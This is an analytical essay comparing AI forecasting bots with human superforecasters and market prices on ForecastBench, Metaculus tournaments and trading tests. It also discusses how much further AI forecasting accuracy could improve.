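Many of the bots' failures are simple mistakes. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units. Others have misread an open question as already settled and submitted a near-certain forecast. Some builders therefore cap their bots' probabilities. Under Metaculus' logarithmic scoring, a bot that forecasts 97% instead of 99.9% scores about 3 points less if the event happens and about 340 points more if it doesn't. The cap raises the bot's average score if the bot is wrong in more than about one such case in 115.

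Before 2026, developers were claiming that their systems matched superforecasters, mostly on the basis of backtests. The AIA system, for example, had a Brier score of 0.108 on two old rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Information about outcomes can leak into a backtest and make a system look more accurate than it is, so the live comparisons are better evidence.

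### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (market questions), and half are built from datasets such as share prices (dataset questions). The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. Dominus reports that they made their predictions on a single day, July 21, 2024.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up numbers and working out base rates.

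For the overall score, the institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters only in the sense that the data can't rule out a tie. Equally accurate forecasters would often produce a result like Cassi's. The other three p-values are lower, and a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce them.

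By autumn, superforecasters and the best specialised AI had almost identical overall scores. Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the AI, compared with 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. These convert back to difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of about 0.097 for the top two, 0.138 for ordinary people and 0.15 for the other language models.

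Good Judgment disputes that any of this amounts to parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compares constantly improving systems with a "frozen human baseline" of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. The firm has a stake in the answer, but parts of its objection are sound.

The age of the baseline may matter because human skill may have changed and the adjustment for question difficulty may be imperfect. The institute has doubts about the adjustment. Human forecasters also now have AI tools, and Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters working today might therefore beat their own 2024 scores.

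Working alone was a real handicap for the humans, given how well superforecasters did in teams in the Good Judgment Project. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts recovers some of the benefit of a team, but not what members learn by arguing with each other. The objection that the humans couldn't update their forecasts is weaker, because the AI entries also get only one forecast on each market question.

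A reader of Bastani and colleagues' article complained of the opposite bias, saying that comparing a crowd's median with a single AI entry favours the humans. That objection is fair for a single language model, but less so for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models before submitting a forecast.

Good Judgment also objects to "market questions" that need little judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that AI has a structural advantage on weather, sports and financial data. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on what the forecasts are for. Fast data work should count as skill if someone wants forecasts of rainfall or exchange rates, but a person who wants forecasts of coups learns less from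 the overall score.

The superforecasters also objected that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This objection has some force against Cassi's lead on market questions, because Cassi's entry was the best of the hundreds scored by then. It applies less to the overall finding, since entries from three separate developers were close to the human score.

The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions are also too few to establish a lead as small as Cassi's. Dominus' confidence interval for their score on these questions implies a standard error of about 0.009 on the Brier scale, and Cassi was ahead by about 0.005. Even if Cassi's score were known perfectly, its lead would have to reach about 0.017 to be significant at the usual 5% level. More AI forecasts can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the superforecasters' score. The two sides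 faced different mixes of close and near-certain questions, which could have biased the comparison, but Dominus found that correcting for this moved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

New human forecasts would settle much of the dispute. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to repeat the flaw and would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates, questions from real decision-makers and a public dashboard. Its main complaint, which Hatch makes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, is that the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. FutureEval doesn't have this problem.

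### FutureEval's ten Pros against ten bots

FutureEval gives humans and bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots, including 62 of Metaculus's own, competed on 297 scored questions about events due by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus paid ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, to answer 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

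Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that had scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better.

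| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, from the p-value |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 50% chance and the Pros gave it 61%. They would score −0.26 if the Pros gave it 50.1%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The interval is consistent with a modest lead for either side, but not with a lead close to the Pros' advantage in the second quarter of 2025.

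The bots did not improve steadily. They did worse in the first half of 2025 than in late 2024, then nearly caught up by the next comparison. Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but the table has no score for that period, so it can't show when the bots improved between those two comparisons. The change from spring to summer 2026 was far too small to be significant.

Individual Pros still look better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, down from nine in spring. This is compatible with a tie between the teams, because combining forecasts seems to help the bots more than the Pros. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

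The individual ranking also slightly favors the Pros. Metaculus ranks by total points, so a bot that leaves questions unanswered tends to rank lower. One bot from the company Preseen averaged 23.2 points in spring, which would have placed it fifth among humans and bots, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. Ranking by total points does make it harder to place high through luck on a few questions.

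Adding more bots to a team eventually stops improving its score. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Someone who tried to match the Pros by averaging all available AI forecasts would do much worse than someone who first checked which bots were good.

FutureEval's main limits are that about a hundred shared questions a season are too few to separate teams this close, and that all of the questions resolve within a few months. The results by question type are even less certain. In spring the bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but only nine of the shared questions were multiple-choice.

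### What fifty Cup questions can show

The Metaculus Cup is the contest most often in the news. Any person or bot can enter, and each season has about fifty questions on subjects like elections in Nepal or a US attack on Iran. Mantic, a British AI forecasting company, came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup and fourth that autumn. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

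Bots did better still in the summer 2026 Cup. On August 20, about a week before the autumn season opened, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, then Cassi with 557 and Mantic with 533. Bots held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

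Fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably. GreeneiBot2, FutureEval's winning bot in spring 2026, averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, with a margin of error of ±3.7. Over 50 questions, the margin would grow by a factor of √(288/50), to about 8.9. The bot in tenth place averaged 13.9, only 5 points less. If the Cup's questions are about as noisy, its first and tenth places could easily swap on another fifty. Similarly, the formula used earlier for human volunteers gives an expected correlation of only about 0.48 between scores in two successive Cups, if each question is as informative as the volunteers' questions were.

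Counting entrants who answered few questions can also make a result look better than it is. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half. Metaculus reports both figures. When a company advertises a percentile, the useful figure is the one calculated among entrants who answered most of the questions.

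A single Cup therefore can't show that laertes is better than the humans just below it. Several strong finishes in a row by different bots are harder to explain as luck, and are decent evidence that the best bots now forecast about as well as the leading humans.

### Do the same bots stay on top?

The bots' published rankings allow a rough version of the persistence test that researchers ran on human forecasters. They suggest that mostly the same developers do well, though their order within that group changes.

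Three companies have repeatedly placed near the top of fields with more than a hundred bots, which would be odd if placings were mostly luck, although a company that enters several bots has more chances. Mantic is the clearest case. Besides its Cup results, it came fourth among the bots in spring 2026's FutureEval. Preseen's bots came second and fifth in that tournament, and the company came third in the same season's Cup. Cassi came sixth in FutureEval, led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July and came fourth in the Cup in August.

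First place is much less stable. A Metaculus bot built on OpenAI's o1 won FutureEval in the first quarter of 2025, and Metaculus reports that an open-source bot by a developer called Panshul won in the second. That bot was outside the top ten in spring 2026, when GreeneiBot2 won. The company FutureSearch reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that its bot was leading a field of 163 part-way through the summer season. The bot had finished 41st in spring, when it answered only 51 questions, but its average score on those was good enough for the top five. Much of its rise may have come from answering more questions.

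Metaculus' own bots lost their lead as rivals caught up, though their method had not become worse. Each season they use almost the same short prompt with a news search and whichever model is new. From late 2024 to mid-2025, their best placings were fourth, sixth, first and second. In autumn 2025 the best came tenth, and in spring 2026 none made the top ten. Early on, having the newest model was enough to beat most rivals. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers in Metaculus' survey also had a frontier model, and winning began to depend on the scaffold.

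These are the track records of developers, who can change their programs over time. Cassi, for example, revised how its program gathers and combines information between January and July 2026.

FutureEval contains a cleaner test of whether skill persists within a single season. Metaculus picks its ten bots on one set of questions and scores them on another, and in summer they scored about 12 points higher than the team of all the bots. So the differences in skill among bots are large enough to carry over to new questions from the same few months. To test persistence over a longer period, Metaculus could enter the same ten winning programs a year later, unchanged except for access to current news.

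### A tie, at a very different price

In December 2026 the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans on short-term questions with clear answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they "equal or beat" top humans, but "equal" has better support. Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions is well within the margin of error, the Pro team has finished at least slightly ahead in all six FutureEval comparisons, and a few individual Pros may still be better than any single bot. There is much less evidence on questions that resolve years from now, or on questions about what would happen if a government chose one policy over another.

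AI forecasters cost far less than the best human forecasters, so the two aren't interchangeable even when they are equally accurate. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. The 15 best-placed bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey cost about $1.40 per question to run. At that rate, a company could ask 1,000 questions for $1,400, or rerun one question every day for three months for about $126. These figures exclude developers' salaries, which don't rise with each new question.

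AI forecasters work fast enough to read more sources than humans do. De Neufville estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system went through Amharic election results in PDFs from the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A human could do either, but few would take the time for one question out of fifty.

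An AI system that only matched superforecasters could still have an edge over everyone else, because it could forecast many more questions. Most organisations have never had a superforecaster's view on whether a particular supplier will miss a deadline or a provincial court will block a permit. Without the AI system, they would use a manager's guess or last quarter's estimate. The system could beat those forecasts on thousands of questions, provided its accuracy in tournaments carries over to questions that obscure.

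## Testing whether an AI forecaster knows more than the market price

An AI system that matches superforecasters on questions with a market price may add no information beyond that price, since copying the price already scores well. The superforecasters on ForecastBench could also see market prices, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

ForecastBench's organisers run their own language models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. By Dominus' count, the typical index score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 for simply copying the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that makes it easy to spot when models score below the market by including a "Market Baseline", an entrant that always submits the market's probability.

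Showing a system the price can also hide a lack of research. The hedge fund Bridgewater, which built the AIA Forecaster, tested this on ForecastBench's market questions. *AIA Forecaster* reports that a version without search had a Brier score of 0.116. Adding search improved the score to 0.085, while giving the system the price instead of search improved it to 0.103, about 42% of the gain from search.

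### The encompassing test

A better test is whether the AI's forecast improves on a prediction made from the price alone. Economists call this an encompassing test, because the price "encompasses" a forecast that adds nothing to it. The usual version is a regression on log odds:

logit(P) = a + b·logit(price) + c·logit(AI forecast),

where P is the probability that the event happens. If c is zero, the AI's forecast adds nothing. If c stays above zero on new questions, the forecast contains information that the price lacks. An AI forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still have a positive c, provided its errors differ from the market's.

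One way to run the test:

1. Fix the AI system and the source of questions before any of them resolve.
2. Record the AI's forecast and the price at the same minute. Hide the price from the AI, and block websites that display it.
3. Fit a, b and c on the earlier half of the questions.
4. Use those values to predict the later half, and compare the log score with that of the same equation fitted to prices alone.
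5. Treat all questions about one event as a single cluster when estimating the uncertainty.

The fourth step uses a fitted price because raw prices have known biases. Contracts on long shots, for example, tend to cost too much. An AI forecast that only lowered the market's probabilities for long shots would improve on the raw price, but anyone could make that correction without an AI.

Hiding the price from the AI matters because the regression can't reliably separate the contributions of a forecast and a price that move together. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compared 46 pairs of ForecastBench entries that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including it typically lowered c by 0.19, although the forecasts added about as much information beyond the price as those made without it.

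The coefficient is also noisy. When Vaticinus ranked entries by c on two random halves of the questions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores. A leaderboard of c values would therefore mostly reflect luck. Subtracting the price's Brier score from each entry's doesn't help either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged when all entries answer the same questions. In the July 2024 round, the top model by this measure was a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt and still scored 0.030 worse than the price.

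### Blending a 60% price with a 70% forecast

Suppose the price is 60%, the AI says 70%, and earlier questions gave a = 0, b = 0.67 and c = 0.33. The log odds are 0.405 for the price and 0.847 for the AI, so the blend is

0.67 × 0.405 + 0.33 × 0.847 = 0.551,

which converts back to 63.4%. With b = 1 and c = 0, the answer would have stayed at 60%.

If such events really happen 63.4% of the time, the expected Brier scores are 0.236 for the AI, 0.233 for the price and 0.232 for the blend. The AI has the worst score, yet blending its forecast with the price improves on the price alone. A trader who believed the 70% forecast would expect to make 10 cents on each contract bought at 60 cents, but would average 3.4 cents. Kalshi's fee would take about half of that, by the formula in *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026).

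An improvement this small is hard to confirm. The blend's lead over the price would reach two standard errors only after about 3,200 independent questions like this one. If the right adjustment were 10 points instead of 3.4, about 340 questions would be enough.

### Bridgewater's blend

The best published evidence that an AI forecaster had information missing from liquid market prices comes from Bridgewater. Its researchers took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They asked for forecasts at five dates in each market's life, for a total of 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111, but a blend of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best blend gave the AI a weight of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47.

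The five forecasts on each market share one outcome, so the evidence is closer to 322 independent questions than to 1,610. An interval that treats all 1,610 forecasts as independent is too narrow.

The other problem is that this was a backtest. Leakage is especially harmful in an encompassing test because a leaked outcome is information the price didn't have. Bridgewater estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. On ForecastBench questions, its worst-case correction worsened the AI's Brier score by less than 0.001, while the blend's advantage over the price was about 0.005. If leakage was equally mild on the market questions, the blend would still beat the price after correction.

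Tao and colleagues show how severe leakage can be by rerunning searches for 60 questions after they had settled, using the search companies' date filters. One company's results nearly revealed the outcome on 92% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results the researchers had saved while the questions were open.

In August 2025, Bridgewater also ran a live test, which leakage can't affect. The AI scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to tell the two scores apart.

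### 527 forecasters against the price

Dominus tested the market price against all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

Two entries passed the test without the correction. Cassi scored 0.022 better than the market price (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

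The test compares forecasts with the market price on the due date, not the older price in the prompts. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price "they were handed", and some of them may have done no worse than if they had copied the older price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below the level of copying it. For claims about profit, the newer price is the right comparison because nobody can trade at a price from ten days ago.

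### What the Vaticinus preprint measured

Vaticinus reports the most negative result. Its preprint names no individual authors, and the organisation develops forecasting systems itself, but it used public data and says it has released its code. It measured how much the log score improves when the regression includes an AI's forecasts as well as the price. Even worthless forecasts improve the fit by about 1/(2N) per question for N questions, so Vaticinus subtracted that amount.

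Across 370,972 forecasts in 25 ForecastBench rounds, the remaining gain averaged 0.0012 per forecast. It did not rise between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. The gain for superforecasters was 0.091, about 75 times as large, in the only round with human data.

The human gain of 0.091 looks too large. Given how log scores relate to betting growth, it would turn $100 into roughly $900,000 over 100 successive bets before fees, while a gain of 0.0012 would produce about $113. An outdated market price probably explains part of the human gain. Vaticinus gives the price's Brier score as 0.131 on the superforecasters' 56 questions, but Dominus gives 0.100 on almost the same set, using the price on the due date. Vaticinus therefore seems to have used the price from ten days earlier. The superforecasters had seen the news since then, including the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

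The finding about AI is also narrower than the preprint's title suggests. Most of the entries were plain language models without their own search tools, so they lacked recent news that the price reflected. Outside teams' systems with research tools showed a gain of 0.0040, but it falls to about zero when their best round is excluded. The preprint is good evidence that larger models alone don't add much to a price, but it offers little evidence about specialised systems such as Cassi's.

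### Live questions with the price hidden

Tao and colleagues came closest to a clean test. In September 2026 they saved search results for open questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, and later gave them to mid-range models such as Claude Sonnet 5 without showing the market price. They left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, where a forecaster can add little to the price. At the last forecast before each event, across the 144 questions that settled, the price scored 0.176 and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244.

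The models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.219. Blending it with the market price at a weight of 0.2 scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone. A linear blend's Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight, so these two scores and the price's own determine the whole curve. The curve implies that giving the AI forecast any positive weight would have made the blend less accurate than the price.

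This conflicts with Bridgewater's result, and differences between the systems may explain why. The AIA Forecaster combines ten runs that each choose their own searches, whereas Tao and colleagues' models made single forecasts from the results of searches they hadn't chosen. Missing information was their main weakness. For one album, which sold 61,000 in its first week, the projections in the search results were at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. Where the models did much worse than the price, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts they hadn't found as to facts they had misread.

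Other tests are less informative about prices. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) finds that the leading models roughly matched Polymarket once they could retrieve information, but on only 54 questions. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 216 resolved Polymarket markets, with an archive of Reddit posts to search. They kept only markets where the archive strongly supported the actual outcome, which favours any system that searches it. Even so, searching made the models worse at questions about which song would top the charts, because they treated fans' excitement as evidence.

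### Bots that traded

Trading tests also account for trading costs and the timing of trades. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, they lost only 1.1% on average over the final month, though one never traded there. These were general models with a search tool and a place to keep notes, and newer models have since replaced them.

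A partial record can also be misleading. One account, traded by a version of xAI's Grok, was up 15.5% on February 6 but finished down 20%. Someone who had stopped that day could have advertised a 15% return in less than four weeks.

Tao and colleagues simulated buying whichever side a model favoured when its forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 points, then selling about two days later. These trades lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar because prices tended to move further away from the model's forecast.

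*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports that for seven of twelve models, the share of winning bets fell from over 50% to below 30% as the gap between the model's forecast and the market price grew to 50 points. Those bets didn't necessarily lose money, since a contract priced 50 points below the forecast costs at most 50 cents. But if a model's forecasts were accurate, the contracts it bought at 30 cents with a forecast of 80% would win about eight times in ten.

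### Three claims of success

The boldest claims come from companies that sell AI forecasts. An Astral Codex Ten post reports that Preseen's founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Preseen's bot also came first in Market Pulse, Metaculus' finance tournament. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. The post treats both companies' accounts as true but doesn't include trading records.

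The Kalshi claim would be hard to explain by luck alone. If every price were fair, no betting strategy could have more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because the account's expected value would never rise above $35. A few gamblers among hundreds of thousands might manage it, but far fewer companies run AI forecasters. If the figures are right and the founder added no money later, Preseen almost certainly had some advantage over the prices it traded at.

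That advantage may have come from small markets that few people had checked, rather than from better judgement about world events. When asked whether he could repeat the feat, the founder said no, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports an extreme case on Manifold, a play-money site. In markets on whether users would achieve their own goals, "yes" happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. Someone could have profited on paper by betting "no" in all of them, without knowing anything about the users.

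FutureSearch's figure is harder to interpret. Its portfolio was market-neutral, meaning it combined bets on some shares with bets against others so that general rises and falls roughly cancelled out. If shares fell 15% in a year, such a portfolio could "beat the market by 25%" by earning 10%. The length of the record also matters. If the gap between the portfolio and the market typically varies by 20 percentage points a year, a 25-point lead after one year is 1.25 standard errors. At that pace, the lead would take about two and a half years to reach two standard errors.

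Market Pulse is a contest between forecasters, so winning it shows an edge over the other entrants but doesn't show an edge over market prices. An entrant could do well on a question about a share price by copying the probability implied by options, which are contracts to buy or sell the share at a set price. A good placing also may not last. The Preseen bot that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup was 40th partway through the summer one.

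Each claim needs different records to separate forecasting from the other explanations.

| Other explanation | Preseen on Kalshi | FutureSearch in shares | Preseen in Market Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Profit recalculated at prices an hour and a day after each trade | Returns if every purchase had waited for the next day's close | Scores against option prices at the minute of each forecast |
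| Neglected small markets | Profit broken down by each market's trading volume | Returns broken down by company size | Scores on heavily traded assets only |
| Risk taking | Each stake as a share of the account, and the largest fall | Daily returns, borrowing and the worst loss | Every probability, to see whether a few extreme forecasts decided the result |
| Survivorship | Every account and bot the company ran, including the losers | Every portfolio it started, with start dates | Every bot it entered, and their later results |

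### How weak benchmark scores and real profits fit together

An AI that scores worse than the market price on a benchmark could still make money, because a trader doesn't have to bet on every question. Suppose its Brier score is 0.02 worse than the price's on 950 markets and 0.06 better on another 50. Its overall score is 0.016 worse, but it could profit by betting only on the 50 if it recognised them in advance. Recognising them is difficult, as the losses from betting on every disagreement show.

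Some of those 50 might be markets where the price is slow to react. In Tao and colleagues' test, reviews of a new release appeared online with scores above the question's threshold. The models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. Others might be specialised markets. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) finds that combining the market price with a language model's forecast improved predictions of which words executives would say in earnings calls.

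A test could also use unscheduled events. Fan and colleagues found that a day before the first public report, Polymarket prices favoured the correct outcome for only 56% of 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions they checked. A better forecaster therefore has more room to beat the market on unscheduled events, although some of the events the market missed may have been impossible to predict from public information.

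A bot can also profit without an original forecast. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who treated Polymarket's prices as correct and bet on Kalshi accordingly would have made 73 cents per dollar on the 2024 national presidential contest. Those trades all depended on one election, and the same method lost money in governors' races. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in a small simulation, better rules for choosing trades, setting their size and limiting risk improved results without changing the forecasts.

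The published tests and the profit claims mostly concern different systems. The tests that found no edge used general models with simple tools, while Preseen and FutureSearch have worked on research methods and choosing markets. A company with a profitable method also has little reason to publish it. The evidence is therefore strong that an ordinary language model won't beat a busy market, but it doesn't rule out an edge for a specialised system in markets that few others watch.

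## Judging how large an AI lead could grow and how long it could last

The best AI forecasters matched the best humans in 2026, and nobody knows how much further they can go. In an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think machines far outperform people only where a human limitation such as speed matters a lot, as it does in chess. They also think that forecasts of world events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained humans already make little error beyond that.

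Both a tie and a narrow AI win are consistent with that prediction. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), but a single Cup is weak evidence of a lead. In July, Metaculus users had given an AI win that season a 15% chance, as Astral Codex Ten reported.

Since parity, Kapoor and Narayanan have restated their general position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Forecasting is hard to place on that scale because every question gets a definite answer, but only after weeks or months. Developers therefore can't train a model on outcomes as quickly as they can train one against a chess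 opponent.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A fair test would use only geopolitical questions and compare the AI with a team of trained humans using simple software tools, since the prediction is about such people. It would correct both sides' calibration using earlier forecasts and set in advance what counts as a meaningful lead. If that lead is a Brier score difference of 0.02, about 100 independent questions would be enough, as in the earlier example.

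FutureEval comes closest. Metaculus says its Pros have three days for each question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts. However, the questions mix geopolitics with petrol prices and aircraft deliveries. The test also gets harder to interpret every year, because a human team's score no longer measures human ability if the team's "simple tools" include a good AI forecaster.

### Football scores and the case for a low ceiling

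The most cited evidence that forecasting has little room at the top is older than language models. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. Their football model uses three numbers: the home team's usual chance of winning, 58%, and each team's share of wins in its last 16 games. The home team's probability is

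0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share)/2.

A home team with 12 wins against visitors with 8 gets 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or 70.5%.

When the researchers predicted the margin of victory, the Las Vegas betting market had a typical error of 13.3 points. The simple model's error was 0.4 points larger, a difference of 3%. Assuming the same home advantage in every game gave an error of 14.5. For films, the market's advantage over a simple model was 6%, by the account of Alexander (2026) in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

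Daniel Reeves, one of the study's authors, still thinks the result generalises. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it in the next couple of years. He makes an exception for true superintelligence and expects AI to become far better than humans at most other tasks.

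Alexander replies that 3% is a misleading way to express the difference. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by only 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, which is half as much again. The study's other figures support him. It reports "discrimination", the square root of resolution in the Brier decomposition, as 0.17 for the Las Vegas market and 0.14 for the model. Squaring those gives 0.029 and 0.020, so the market had roughly 50% more resolution, although because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

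His other objection is that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. Goel and colleagues had already checked the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The simple model did even better in those games, so close contests don't explain its performance. It captured 1.6 of the 1.9 points by which the market beat the constant home advantage, compared with 0.8 of 1.2 over all games.

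But geopolitical questions are clearly more predictable than football. Alexander calculates that Metaculus' Pros beat a constant 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football markets beat it by 0.04. Some of the Pros' margin takes no knowledge of the events. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved "no", so a constant forecast of 33% would have beaten 50% by 0.03. Still, the football figures can't be a ceiling for geopolitics, because people have already exceeded them.

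Past scores can't show the limit of forecasting accuracy either. If every forecaster gave a coup a 5% chance and it happened, the coup may have been unpredictable, or all of them may have missed the same evidence. If new models kept improving at other tasks for two years while their forecasting scores on new questions stayed flat, that would be better evidence of a limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right.

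### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will forecast far better than the best humans. To estimate how much better, he uses a scale based on Metaculus' scores. Always forecasting 50% scores −20, the best specialised AI about 30, Pro Forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, between 40 and 50. He proposes three analogies for the best score an AI could reach.

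- The market anchor assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as the markets in Goel and colleagues' study improved on simple models. That gives 56.
- The team anchor assumes that AI will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professional superforecasters. That gives 65.
- The chess anchor starts from the head start that a top chess program can now give the best humans, about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds it to three, which is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the difference between Samotsvety and the Pros gives about 85.

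He converts these scores into probabilities. If skilled humans have set a market's price at 50% and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the anchor.

The team and chess anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score, which is uncertain. The team's own track record page suggests 50, but Alexander calls it "something of an advertisement", and one of his reviewers suggested 40 for messier conditions. With 40, the team anchor falls from 65 to 45. Adding three times the team's lead over the Pros to the team's score gives 95 if Samotsvety scores 50, but 55 if it scores 40. Alexander also says he guessed some of the scale's reference points with rough arithmetic and help from AI. The anchors help in working out what a lead of a given size would mean, but they are weak evidence about how large a lead to expect.

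### What a four-point gain requires

Moving from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the AI would often have to disagree strongly with the market. Take many questions priced at m, and let p be the AI's forecast on each. If the price is calibrated, a share m of the events happen. If the AI is calibrated too, events to which it gives probability p happen with frequency p, and its forecasts average m. Its average forecast on the events that do happen is then

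E[p²]/m = (m² + Var(p))/m = m + Var(p)/m.

The gain is the variance of the AI's forecasts divided by the base rate, m. At m = 0.5, a gain of 0.04 requires a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14. An AI's forecasts would have about that standard deviation if they were 64% for half of these events and 36% for the other half. Among the events that happened, 64% would have had a forecast of 64% and the rest a forecast of 36%, for an average of 54%.

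The same variance is also the improvement in the Brier score, since the price scores 0.25 on these questions.

| Anchor | Average forecast on events that happen | Typical disagreement with a 50% price | AI's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Team | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| Chess | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

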